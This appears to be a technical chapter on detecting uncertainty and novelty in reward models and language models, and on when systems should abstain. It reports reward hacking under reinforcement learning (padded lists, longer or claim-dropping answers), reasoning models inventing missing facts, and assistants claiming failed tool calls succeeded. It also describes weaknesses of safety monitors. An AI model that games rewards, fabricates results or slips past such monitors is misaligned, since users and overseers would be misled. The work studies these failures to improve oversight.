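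In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 candidates, true quality did not decline when candidates were ranked by the ensemble's lowest reward or with a variance penalty. When the labels were noisy, it did decline under the plain mean. In reinforcement learning, using the lowest reward or the variance penalty reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, prevented it. With a single reward model, preventing the decline required a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

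The difference between the two settings may come from how far each moves the policy. Best-of-n can move it by at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 8.4 even for 12,500 candidates. Many of the reinforcement learning runs moved it much further.

The arbitrary zero point causes trouble for ensembles too. Suppose one member gives two responses rewards of 2 and 1, and another gives them 12 and 11. Both favor the first response by one point, but their rewards for each response differ by ten. A variance penalty would count that as disagreement, and taking the lowest reward would always select the first member's. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero.

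#### Errors that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much the members of an ensemble differ. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out data, but two models with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more often, and gave each other's top choices scores that were too high.

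An ensemble of reward models is more useful if its members differ in pretraining. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n with such an ensemble beat the policy's ordinary output on 90% of prompts, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for an average single model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so these win rates may be too high.

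Even the more varied ensembles didn't stop some kinds of reward hacking, in which the policy earns high rewards without giving better responses. After reinforcement learning, about half of an assistant's answers were in list format, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and dropped their numbers, since making fewer claims left less room for error. The ensemble members all rated these changes as improvements, so measuring their disagreement didn't reveal the problem.

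Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward model ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Ensembles in driving perception have the same weakness when every member labels a crate "road". But nothing in driving makes such crates more common, whereas training can push a policy toward responses far from the reward models' training data.

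Adding reward models to an ensemble doesn't remove an error they all share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its mean reward approaches the policy that would result from training on the average of all possible members. Independent errors shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of members, but if that average is biased, the policy still converges to one trained on the biased reward.

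Disagreement isn't a reliable measure of distance from the training data either. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) found more disagreement on responses closer to the reward model's training data, though the experiment was small and had only three training settings.

### Penalising uncertain responses

Suppose an ensemble of three reward models scores these responses to the same question:

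| Response | True quality | Rewards | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, correct answer | 2.0 | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Off-topic answer | −1.0 | 6.0, 0.5, 0.4 | 2.3 | −0.3 |
| Padded list | 0.5 | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

The first model alone would rank the off-topic answer highest. If the policy had written only the first two responses, the mean would also rank it highest, and the penalty would correct the mistake. But when the padded list is included, the mean, the lowest reward and the penalised reward all rank the list highest. Once a penalty has removed the errors on which the models differ, selection favours the errors they share.

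*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model that predicts a mean rating and a standard deviation for each of several qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. Its training data contains ratings of individual responses, which give its scores a fixed zero point that a model trained only on preferences lacks. Xu and colleagues note that such ratings are scarcer than preferences. The researchers use the standard deviation to estimate ambiguity, and the largest gap between the members of a three-model ensemble to estimate ignorance. Both estimates were higher on arithmetic problems, which the researchers used as a stand-in for novel inputs because language models of the time were bad at them.

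They then trained a policy by reinforcement learning and penalised responses whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. Without a penalty, the trained policy beat its starting point in 60.2% of comparisons, as judged by GPT-4. All three thresholds they tried gave better results, and the loosest, 50, gave the best. At the stricter thresholds of 10 and 30, the policy learned less because too few responses avoided the penalty. Penalising uncertainty can limit learning in this way because a response can be unusual by being unusually good.

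#### Novelty instead of disagreement

Yu and colleagues used a novelty score that needs only one reward model. They trained a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's internal features from the policy's ordinary responses to GSM8K questions. If the network poorly predicts the features of a new response, that response is probably unlike those in its training data. They used the prediction error as the novelty score and subtracted it from the reward after putting both on the same scale.

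| Selection rule | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 79.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Highest reward minus novelty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Lowest novelty | 81.3% | 80.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline. But a rule that ignored the reward and chose the least novel response did almost as well there, and on BigBench-Hard it did twice as well as the combined rule at n = 512. The penalty can't make a reward model informative on problems it can't score accurately, and the best use of a novelty score on those problems may be as a signal to ignore the reward.

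Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000. The novelty penalty moved it to 996th, probably because the answer lacked the required format. A familiar format is a useful sign on maths problems with a fixed answer line, but it is of little use for judging the quality of an essay.

A more powerful prediction network fitted the features better but was a slightly worse detector, because it also learned to predict the features of novel responses. Density models for images can show the same pattern. Predicting the features of a randomly initialised network, a common method in reinforcement learning, worked much worse than predicting the reward model's own features.

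The policy in these tests was never trained against the novelty score. In reinforcement learning, it could learn to write wrong answers in a familiar style, which would avoid the novelty penalty and still score highly on the reward model. The result at 512 candidates is encouraging, but it doesn't test the much stronger optimization of reinforcement learning.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

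Penalizing uncertainty treats a response as worse because the reward model can't judge it. Xu and colleagues instead send such cases to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before giving a verdict. DeepSeek-R1 is much more accurate than the reward model on difficult comparisons, but too slow to judge every pair during training.

Their reward model reads both responses together and predicts the difference in reward directly. Any constant that depends only on the prompt cancels out, so the uncertainty of the prediction has a clear meaning. They measure it with a method called SNGP, which needs only one model:

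u = √(1 + c φᵀΣφ)

Here φ is a list of features of the pair, and c is a scaling factor. The matrix Σ is larger in directions that the training pairs cover less well, so u rises with distance from the training data. If u exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to the judge.

The researchers trained this model on 6,766 preference pairs. To test whether the flag helped, they compared sending flagged pairs to the judge with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. RewardBench and RM-Bench are collections of response pairs in which the better response is known. RM-Bench is harder because the worse response often has a more attractive style.

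| Benchmark | Share sent to judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

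On RM-Bench, sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to the judge achieved 69% of the improvement the judge could provide. Random selection achieved 45%, about as expected. The flag is clearly informative, but it doesn't sharply separate the pairs the reward model gets right from those it gets wrong.

Uncertain pairs also took the judge longer, so counting calls understates how much time the method takes. Sending uncertain pairs to the judge still beat sending random ones when the total time was about equal. On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 24% of pairs took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy, while sending a random 42.5% took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%.

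On the hardest part of RM-Bench, the reward model alone was right on 44.9% of pairs, worse than chance, because it tended to score the better-looking response higher. Sending 44% of all the benchmark's pairs to the judge raised accuracy on the hardest part to 65.3%, still well below the 78.9% that the judge achieved alone. Many pairs that the reward model got wrong because of their style must have had an uncertainty below the threshold, so the flag missed them.

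The effect on a trained policy was modest. With 18% of pairs going to the judge, the policy won 29.8% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 28.5% for random routing and 28.1% with no judge. Training changes the policy's responses, so a threshold that sends 18% of pairs to the judge at the start may send a different share later.

### Rewards for sounding certain

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for biases in five reward models, including the DeBERTa model from the 2023 study and the one that led the RewardBench 2 ranking. One of their tools, an "uncertainty probe", detects hedging in a response, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the answer. It doesn't measure how unsure the reward model is.

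All five models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong answers. When the researchers added the hedge to correct answers and left the wrong ones direct, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. An ensemble of these five models would show little disagreement about hedging. Disagreement in a mixed ensemble is more likely to reveal length bias, because the DeBERTa model favoured long answers while several of the newer models favoured short ones.

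The bias against hedging matters especially for abstention, because training on these rewards encourages a language model to sound certain whether or not it is. The reward model can therefore suppress the warnings that users need.

To reduce the bias, Fein and colleagues averaged each model's internal activations on hedged answers and on direct ones, took the difference between the two averages, and removed that direction from the activations before the model computed its reward. The models then penalised hedging less but still scored direct answers higher than hedged ones on questions they could judge correctly. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

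The same kind of correction didn't work for sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. The researchers selected questions on which each reward model ranked the correct answer first, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The models then preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction associated with agreement also made them less likely to favour a user's suggestion when it was right.

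## Flagging prompts on which a language model is unreliable

A reward model scores finished responses, but a detector for the language model itself can inspect the prompt, the model's internal state or the answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) sorts abstention methods in much the same way. Checking the prompt takes the least compute, because the system can decline before it writes anything. An answer contains more evidence, but only of errors that leave some trace in it.

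### Distance from the training data

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) studied two narrow models, a summariser and an English–French translator, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They fine-tuned the summariser on BBC articles and tested it on other news, Reddit stories and chat dialogues.

Perplexity was a poor novelty score. The summariser's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles had lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles, so perplexity separated the two with an AUROC of 42%, worse than chance. Perplexity measures how predictable the summary is for the model, not how much the article resembles the training data. One common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted", which is useless but probably easy to predict. Perplexity can also miss novel prompts. Few people write a prompt that repeats one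 word 500 times, but a model can predict most of it. The density models that gave high likelihoods to single-colour images failed in a similar way.

Ren and colleagues got better results from distances between embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text inside a model, in this case the average of the final-layer activations over all tokens. They fitted a normal distribution, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, to the embeddings of 10,000 training articles. The novelty score of a new article with embedding z is its Mahalanobis distance:

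MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

A departure from the mean adds more to the distance in directions where the training data varies little. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, each with mean 0, and variances of 4 and 0.25. A text at (3, 0) has a distance of 9/4 = 2.25, while a text at (0, 3) has a distance of 9/0.25 = 36.

Some texts are far from everything, for example because they contain many rare names. Relative Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by subtracting the distance to a background distribution, which Ren and colleagues fitted to general web text:

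RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

Suppose a BBC article full of rare names has an MD of 900 and an MD₀ of 950, and a Reddit story has an MD of 850 and an MD₀ of 700. MD ranks the BBC article as more novel. RMD, which is MD − MD₀, is −50 for the article and 150 for the story, so it correctly ranks the story as more novel. Up to a constant, RMD is twice the logarithm of a ratio of two densities, so it works much like the ratio in the road detector UEM.

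| Novelty score (AUROC) | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom (38 publishers) | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 42.4% | 66.5% | 90.9% | 85.1% |
| MD of the article | 65.1% | 79.9% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| RMD of the article | 82.8% | 93.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| MD of the summary | 94.4% | 93.3% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| RMD of the summary | 95.8% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

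In translation, every score failed to flag a set of legal texts, and most had AUROCs below 50%. Nearly half of the distinct words in these texts also appeared in the training data. But the translator did well on the texts, so an error detector should not have flagged them.

Ren and colleagues then tested how well the scores predict bad output. Crowd workers rated 100 summaries from each of four datasets. On BBC articles, perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.26 with quality, meaning the summary with lower perplexity was better in roughly 63% of pairs. On chat dialogues the correlation fell to 0.07. The RMD of the summary had a correlation of only 0.05 on BBC articles but 0.39 across all four datasets, so it was useful for identifying datasets the model summarised badly but of little use for finding the bad summaries among the BBC articles.

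Adding an input's ranks on the two scores gave 0.25 on BBC articles and 0.42 overall. When a system abstained on the worst-ranked inputs first, it rejected Reddit stories and dialogues early and kept the news articles until it was rejecting more than 30% of all inputs.

A single normal distribution describes varied text poorly because the embeddings can form several clusters, as *Rainproof* (2022) shows for a translation model. If half the training texts lie near −5 and half near 5, the mean is 0, so a text at 0 gets the lowest possible distance although no training text is near it. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) avoid embeddings and compare the probabilities that a model assigns to a text before and after fine-tuning. The original model serves as the background model, but the system has to run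 two large models.

### Ordinary prompts as the reference

A general assistant has no single training set like the BBC articles. In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) build a reference set of about 40,000 acceptable English prompts, drawn equally from three public collections of instructions. They include no harmful examples and treat any prompt that differs greatly from the reference set as a possible threat.

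The method uses three embedding models, each of which turns every prompt into a vector. For each model, it draws a ball around every reference prompt that just reaches the k-th nearest other reference prompt, then records whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and how many. It also draws a ball around the new prompt that reaches the k-th nearest of the other prompts under test, and records whether this ball contains any reference prompts, and how many. These four measurements per model give 12 numbers for each prompt. A simple model fitted to the 12 numbers of safe prompts produces the novelty score.

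These results are for one of the two versions, which draws a boundary around the safe examples. Harmful text is the positive class, and the last column is the share of safe prompts flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of the harmful ones.

| Harmful text | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of workplace (HR) policy | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| Breaches of coding policy | 99.5% | 1.0% |
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 99.4% | 2.0% |
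| Breaches of social media policy | 96.2% | 14.9% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 95.8% | 17.3% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 81.0% | 58.5% |
| BeaverTails (harmful questions) | 60.8% | 87.6% |
| XSTest (harmful questions worded like harmless ones) | 58.0% | 87.6% |

The safe prompts in this test are held-out members of the reference collection, so the best results are hard to interpret. A tweet looks different from an instruction whether or not it is offensive, so a detector could do well on OffensEval by recognising tweets. The method does worst where harmful questions have the same form as ordinary ones. When Ganguly and colleagues used people's preferred chatbot responses as the reference and treated the rejected ones as novel, no method they tried did much better than chance. A person can also disguise a harmful request to resemble familiar text.

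The results in other languages have the same weakness. Ganguly and colleagues report an AUROC between 97.7% and 98.2% on toxic prompts in 14 languages, which they present as evidence that one English reference works everywhere. But a detector that flagged every Hindi prompt would also score well if all the safe prompts were in English, so the test needs to include harmless Hindi prompts too.

OR-Bench is a better test of false alarms because it includes harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. On OR-Bench, the other version of the method had a false alarm rate of 22%, compared with 15% for Llama Guard 3, a classifier trained on examples of harmful text.

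Another doubt is that half of the neighbour counts depend on which other prompts are being tested. In a batch of similar harmful prompts, the ball around each one is small and may contain no reference prompts. Among ordinary traffic, the same prompt would have a larger ball that might contain several, making the prompt look more familiar. The method could therefore perform better on benchmarks than in use. Speed is less of a concern, since checking the text every 20 tokens added 1.5% to 6% to the running time.

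#### Harmless prompts in Swahili

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained their own safety classifiers and novelty detectors on a restricted set of conversations, so they knew what the safety training had left out. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless, familiar conversations, then machine-translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili.

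The safety classifier alone flagged none of the Swahili conversations. With perplexity added to its score, it flagged 10.9%, and with Mahalanobis distance it flagged 98.4%. A false alarm rate of 1% on familiar inputs therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate on harmless unfamiliar ones.

After Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference, the detector flagged 7.6% of such conversations instead of 98.4%. It still caught as many harmful conversations as before, an average of 44.8% across one familiar and seven unfamiliar kinds, compared with 38.8% for the safety classifier alone. But adding examples works only for groups that a developer has thought to sample.

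An ensemble of five safety classifiers caught 37.1%, slightly less than a single classifier, because the five classifiers' outputs were highly correlated. Ensembles of reward models and of road detectors fail in the same way.

### Scoring the prompt and response together

Some prompts are ambiguous on their own. "How can I kill a child" may be a violent request or a question about stopping a child process (a program started by another program). *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) uses the model's reply to tell such cases apart.

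The developer starts with a label for one kind of unwanted prompt, such as "impossible to answer". LLaMA 3 writes 200 prompts that fit the label and 200 that don't, and then answers them all. Each prompt's embedding and its response's embedding form one long list of numbers, Z. Tint fits one normal distribution to the pairs that fit the label (p₊) and another to the rest (p₋). A new pair's score is

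Λ(Z) = log [p₊(Z) / p₋(Z)]

The system can compute this score after every token of the reply and stop early. If it has not decided within 20 tokens, it treats the prompt as familiar and gives no warning.

One test contained 560 prompts that require outside tools, such as a question about the current weather in Berlin, and 300 ordinary instructions. PROOD had an AUROC of 99.1% and an FPR95 of 1.8%, with prompts that fit the label as the positive class. On AdvBench, its AUROC was 97.9% and its FPR95 was 2.1%.

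The size of Tint's lead over other methods is uncertain, because some of the competitors' figures can't be right. For the strongest competitor on AdvBench, Tint reports a 7.8% false positive rate when 95% of the positive class is caught, and an AUROC of 82.1%. A detector with that false positive rate must have an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.922 = 87.6%.

PROOD is a form of outlier exposure, since it needs stand-in examples for every kind of prompt it should catch. It may also depend on the model's replies stating when it can't answer. A reply that begins "I don't have access to live data" is easy to recognise, but an invented forecast for Berlin could look like any other answer about the weather.

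### Comparing several answers

Semantic entropy, a method from 2023, needs no labels or reference data. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. The method then groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups.

Suppose a model gives these five answers to "What is the capital of Australia?":

- Canberra
- It's Canberra
- The capital is Canberra
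- Sydney
- Sydney, in New South Wales

All five answers are worded differently, so the entropy of the exact texts is log 5 = 1.61, the highest possible for five answers. Grouping them by meaning gives two groups, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, so the semantic entropy is −0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4 = 0.67. If all five had meant Canberra, the semantic entropy would be 0.

It would also be 0 if all five had meant Sydney. Semantic entropy measures whether the answers agree, so it can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, however many samples are drawn. Such errors seem likely where the training text contains a common misconception. The score can also be high when nothing is wrong. For example, a model asked to name a French city might give five different correct answers.

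Ling, Zhao and colleagues (2024) also vary the prompt in *Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models*. They ask the same question after different small sets of worked examples, such as sentences labelled by emotion. If the model confidently answers "joy" after one set and "sadness" after another, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the choice of examples.

Ling and colleagues' method splits entropy into the same two parts as an ensemble of driving-perception networks does, but swaps their labels. Disagreement between predictions counts as ignorance in the ensemble, but Ling and colleagues count it as ambiguity because they vary the examples in the prompt while keeping the model fixed.

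### Vision scores on tokens

A language model chooses each token much as an image classifier chooses a label. For each token in its vocabulary, it multiplies its last internal features z by a weight vector w and adds a bias b to get a logit. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) use this similarity in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* to apply two scores from image classification to text. They count any incorrect answer as a hallucination, so they aim to detect errors rather than novelty.

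One of the scores, fDBD, measures how far the features would have to move before another token overtook the top one. If ĉ is the top token and c an alternative, the distance is approximately

D(z, c) = |(w_ĉ − w_c)·z + b_ĉ − b_c| / ‖w_ĉ − w_c‖

The distance is the gap between the two tokens' logits divided by how far apart their weight vectors are, so the same gap gives a larger distance when the vectors are similar. Suppose the gap is 0.5 for two pairs of tokens. If the weight vectors for "big" and "large" are 0.5 apart, the distance is 1. If those for "Paris" and "Rome" are 2 apart, the distance is 0.25, so the choice between the cities counts as less certain.

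The method divides each distance by how far the features are from their average over the training data. It then averages the results over the most likely alternatives, and then over all tokens in the answer. A low result is a sign of error. The other score, NCI, measures how closely the features align with the direction of the top token's weight vector.

Both scores need the average features of the training data, which outsiders can't compute. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues replace this average with the feature vector that makes the logits of all tokens as equal as possible. For a model without bias terms, this is the zero vector. On one test, it worked better than an average computed from that test's own training questions.

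The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones.

| Model and score | Common sense (CSQA) | School maths (GSM8K) | Algebra (AQuA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B: perplexity | 63.2% | 69.6% | 72.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B: semantic entropy | 60.6% | 64.4% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B: NCI | 66.1% | 76.3% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B: fDBD | 69.2% | 76.4% | 76.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B: perplexity | 61.9% | 71.5% | 71.7% |
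| Qwen 2.5 7B: semantic entropy | 59.1% | 66.8% | 69.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B: NCI | 71.6% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B: fDBD | 72.5% | 77.2% | 78.2% |

The vision scores beat perplexity everywhere in the table and add only about 2% to the running time, but they still often rank a right answer as more suspicious than a wrong one. On the larger Qwen3 32B, fDBD reached 80.6% on school maths but only about 65% on the other two tests. Their advantage over perplexity can shrink when answers are a few tokens long, as in trivia quizzes, perhaps because there are fewer tokens to average over.

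The comparison puts semantic entropy at a disadvantage, because researchers designed the method for short factual answers. Correct solutions to a maths problem can take different routes, which makes them hard to group by meaning. The comparison also used only three samples per question. If the method weights groups by their number of answers, three samples allow only three possible scores (0, 0.64 and 1.10). More samples might help, although going from three to ten barely improved another method that compares answers.

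### Do models abstain without a detector?

A separate detector would matter less if language models reliably declined questions they can't answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. These include questions that have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, concern events after the model's training or leave out essential information. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without the dog's weight.

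Most of these questions aren't novel in form. A detector based on embeddings would probably not flag the prednisone question, but an assistant still needs to abstain from answering it.

Another language model judged whether each response abstained and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The share of unanswerable questions on which models abstained ranged from nearly all on one dataset to nearly none on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details. Among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, size made almost no difference to how often they abstained.

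Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the ordinary models they were built from. It fell even on maths and science questions, the subjects of the reasoning training. The researchers made some of these questions by taking standard problems and deleting the facts that come before the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts and solved the problem anyway.

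Longer reasoning didn't help either. As one model's reasoning limit rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions improved, but abstention stayed flat or fell. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

Reasoning training probably reduces abstention because it usually rewards correct final answers and gives a model nothing for pointing out that a question has no answer. Kirichenko and colleagues hypothesise this, and their tests of Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after every training stage, support it. Fine-tuning on demonstrations and preferences mostly improved abstention, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers then reduced it. Reward models that penalise hedging would also reduce abstention.

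The reasoning models' working contained more expressions of uncertainty than their final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. A detector that reads the internal state or the reasoning could therefore catch some cases that the answer alone would not reveal. It would also raise false alarms, because some models write "Wait" and criticise their own work even on questions they get right.

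An instruction listing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with little increase in needless refusals. Developers can also fine-tune a model on examples where the right response is "I don't know". Wen and colleagues report that this improves abstention but can make models refuse questions they could have answered, and that studies disagree on whether the improvement carries over to new subjects.

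*AbstentionBench* tested models from 2024 and early 2025, which are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the rates it reports may not describe current models. The incentive it identifies would remain wherever training rewards only correct answers.

### When an agent should ask for help

An agent takes many actions in a row, and one bad action can spoil the rest. If a task has 20 steps, the agent makes an error on 2% of them, and any uncorrected error ruins the task, the agent fails 33% of the time. Suppose it can ask an expert who is always right, and a detector flags 10% of the steps, which contain half of the errors. The agent then asks about two steps per task, and the failure rate falls to 18%. If it asked about a random 10% of steps, the rate would fall only to 30%. Asking at random is a useful baseline for any method of choosing when to ask, as it was for sending uncertain pairs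 to a stronger judge.

The simplest method is to ask for help whenever a novelty or uncertainty score exceeds a threshold. A developer can also train a second policy to decide at each step whether to act or ask. Reinforcement learning penalizes this policy slightly for each request and heavily for each failed task. The policy can learn which situations lead to failure, including some that look familiar, but the warning signs may differ in environments unlike those it was trained in. A fair test uses environments the policy was not trained in and counts both failures and requests. It should also check whether each request comes before any irreversible action.

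The underlying scores can be weak on conversations that involve tool use. Feng and colleagues' tests include conversations in which an assistant pretends that a missing tool exists or claims that a failed tool call succeeded. Each of the nine methods they tested on a 9-billion-parameter model caught less than 3% of these conversations at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless, familiar ones.

Perplexity failed partly because only a few tokens in such a conversation are odd. Suppose 490 tokens have an average negative log-probability of 2, and ten tokens around the failed call have an average of 8. The ten odd tokens raise the perplexity of the whole conversation only from 7.4 to 8.3, easily within the normal range. Scored alone, they would have a perplexity of about 3,000. An agent that scored each step separately would be more likely to notice them, but it would also make many more comparisons,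 each of which could raise a false alarm.

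## Setting the threshold for abstaining

A novelty or uncertainty score ranks inputs. The threshold for abstaining depends on how much harm errors and abstentions cause, which is determined by factors outside the model.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct output costs nothing, an error costs e and an abstention costs a, all in the same unit. If an output has a probability p of being right, acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − p)e, while abstaining always costs a. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p)e < a, which rearranges to

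p > 1 − a/e

Under Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow derived for machines that read printed characters, the threshold depends only on how many times worse an error is than an abstention. If an error is 20 times as bad, the system should act only when it is more than 95% likely to be right. If an error is twice as bad, 50% is enough. If abstaining is at least as bad as an error, the system should always act.

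Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper mainly from OpenAI, propose a scoring rule for language model tests that gives the same kind of threshold. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where the test's instructions state the value of t. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

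This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A model therefore gets the best score by answering whenever its confidence exceeds t.

The scoring rule becomes Chow's rule if a and e are the points lost compared with a correct answer. Abstaining loses 1 point, so a = 1. An error loses that point plus the penalty, so e = 1 + t/(1 − t) = 1/(1 − t). Then a/e = 1 − t, and the threshold 1 − a/e is t.

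A threshold of t = 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1, and t = 0.9 to a penalty of 9. The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. Older versions of the SAT, a US university entrance exam, deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question. That corresponds to t = 0.2, the chance that a blind guess is right, so such guesses gained nothing on average.

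Most language model tests have no penalty for wrong answers, which means t = 0. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On these tests, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises a model's expected score. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its grading guide, "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer with invented facts.

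Chow's rule requires p to be the true probability that an answer is right. Suppose an error is 20 times as bad as an abstention, and a model is 96% confident in answers of which only 80% are right. The system acts on these answers because 96% is above the rule's threshold of 95%, but the expected loss on each is 0.2 × 20 = 4 times the loss from abstaining. Novel inputs make this kind of overconfidence more likely.

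A novelty score isn't a probability, but a developer can still apply Chow's rule by grouping labelled examples by score and measuring how often the model is right in each group. If the model is right on 99% of inputs that score below 0.2, 96% of those between 0.2 and 0.4, and 85% of those between 0.4 and 0.6, a developer who requires 95% accuracy would set the threshold at 0.4, and one who requires 98% would set it at 0.2.

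### Costs on the road and in a chat

Engineers can list the main harms in advance because only a few outcomes matter: the car drives on safely, hits something, or brakes for nothing. If hitting a crate at high speed is 1,000 times as bad as a needless slowdown, the car should keep going only when the lane is more than 99.9% likely to be clear. At walking pace, the same collision might be only 50 times as bad, and the threshold would be 98%. Heavy traffic behind the car makes sudden braking more dangerous, which lowers the threshold. These ratios are invented, and real ones would be hard to agree on, but engineers could put them in a table by speed and traffic.

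Engineers can't fill in one cost in such a table because a novelty detector reports only that an object is unfamiliar. Shoeb and colleagues point out that an animal on the road calls for a different response from lost cargo, and that a billboard beside the road poses less risk than a pedestrian in strange clothing. Without knowing what the object is, engineers have to assume an average cost or the worst one.

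The harm from a wrong answer varies much more for a chatbot. The same model may answer a quiz question and then a question about how much paracetamol to give a child. If a wrong quiz answer is twice as bad as "I don't know", the confidence threshold for answering is 50%, but if a wrong dose is 200 times as bad, the threshold is 99.5%. With a single threshold of 90%, the model would withhold many useful quiz answers and still give doses with up to a 10% chance of being wrong.

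The stakes can also differ between two people who type the same words. A question about which wild mushrooms are safe to eat might come from a novelist or from someone who has just picked some. The harm from abstaining varies too, since "ask a doctor" is more useful to a person who can see one.

Kalai and colleagues say that penalties should ideally reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, application and user group. They propose stating the threshold t in the instructions for each question, even if its value is somewhat arbitrary. One model could then do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. If the instructions don't state the threshold, a model that answers readily scores better than a cautious one only when the penalty is small.

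A narrow product is more like the car. The developer of a flight-booking assistant might estimate that a wrong booking costs £300 and passing a customer to a human agent costs £6. Chow's rule then gives a confidence threshold of 1 − 6/300, or 98%.

### Thresholds chosen with the answers in hand

Driving research is less useful for choosing a threshold than its benchmark scores suggest. AUROC and AUPRC summarise a detector's performance over all thresholds, but a car has to use one. FPR95 uses a single threshold, but researchers choose the one that catches 95% of the labelled test objects. The obstacle track's standard procedure for scoring whole objects also uses the test labels, to find the threshold with the best pixel-level F1 score. Shoeb and colleagues criticise this because developers seldom have such labels.

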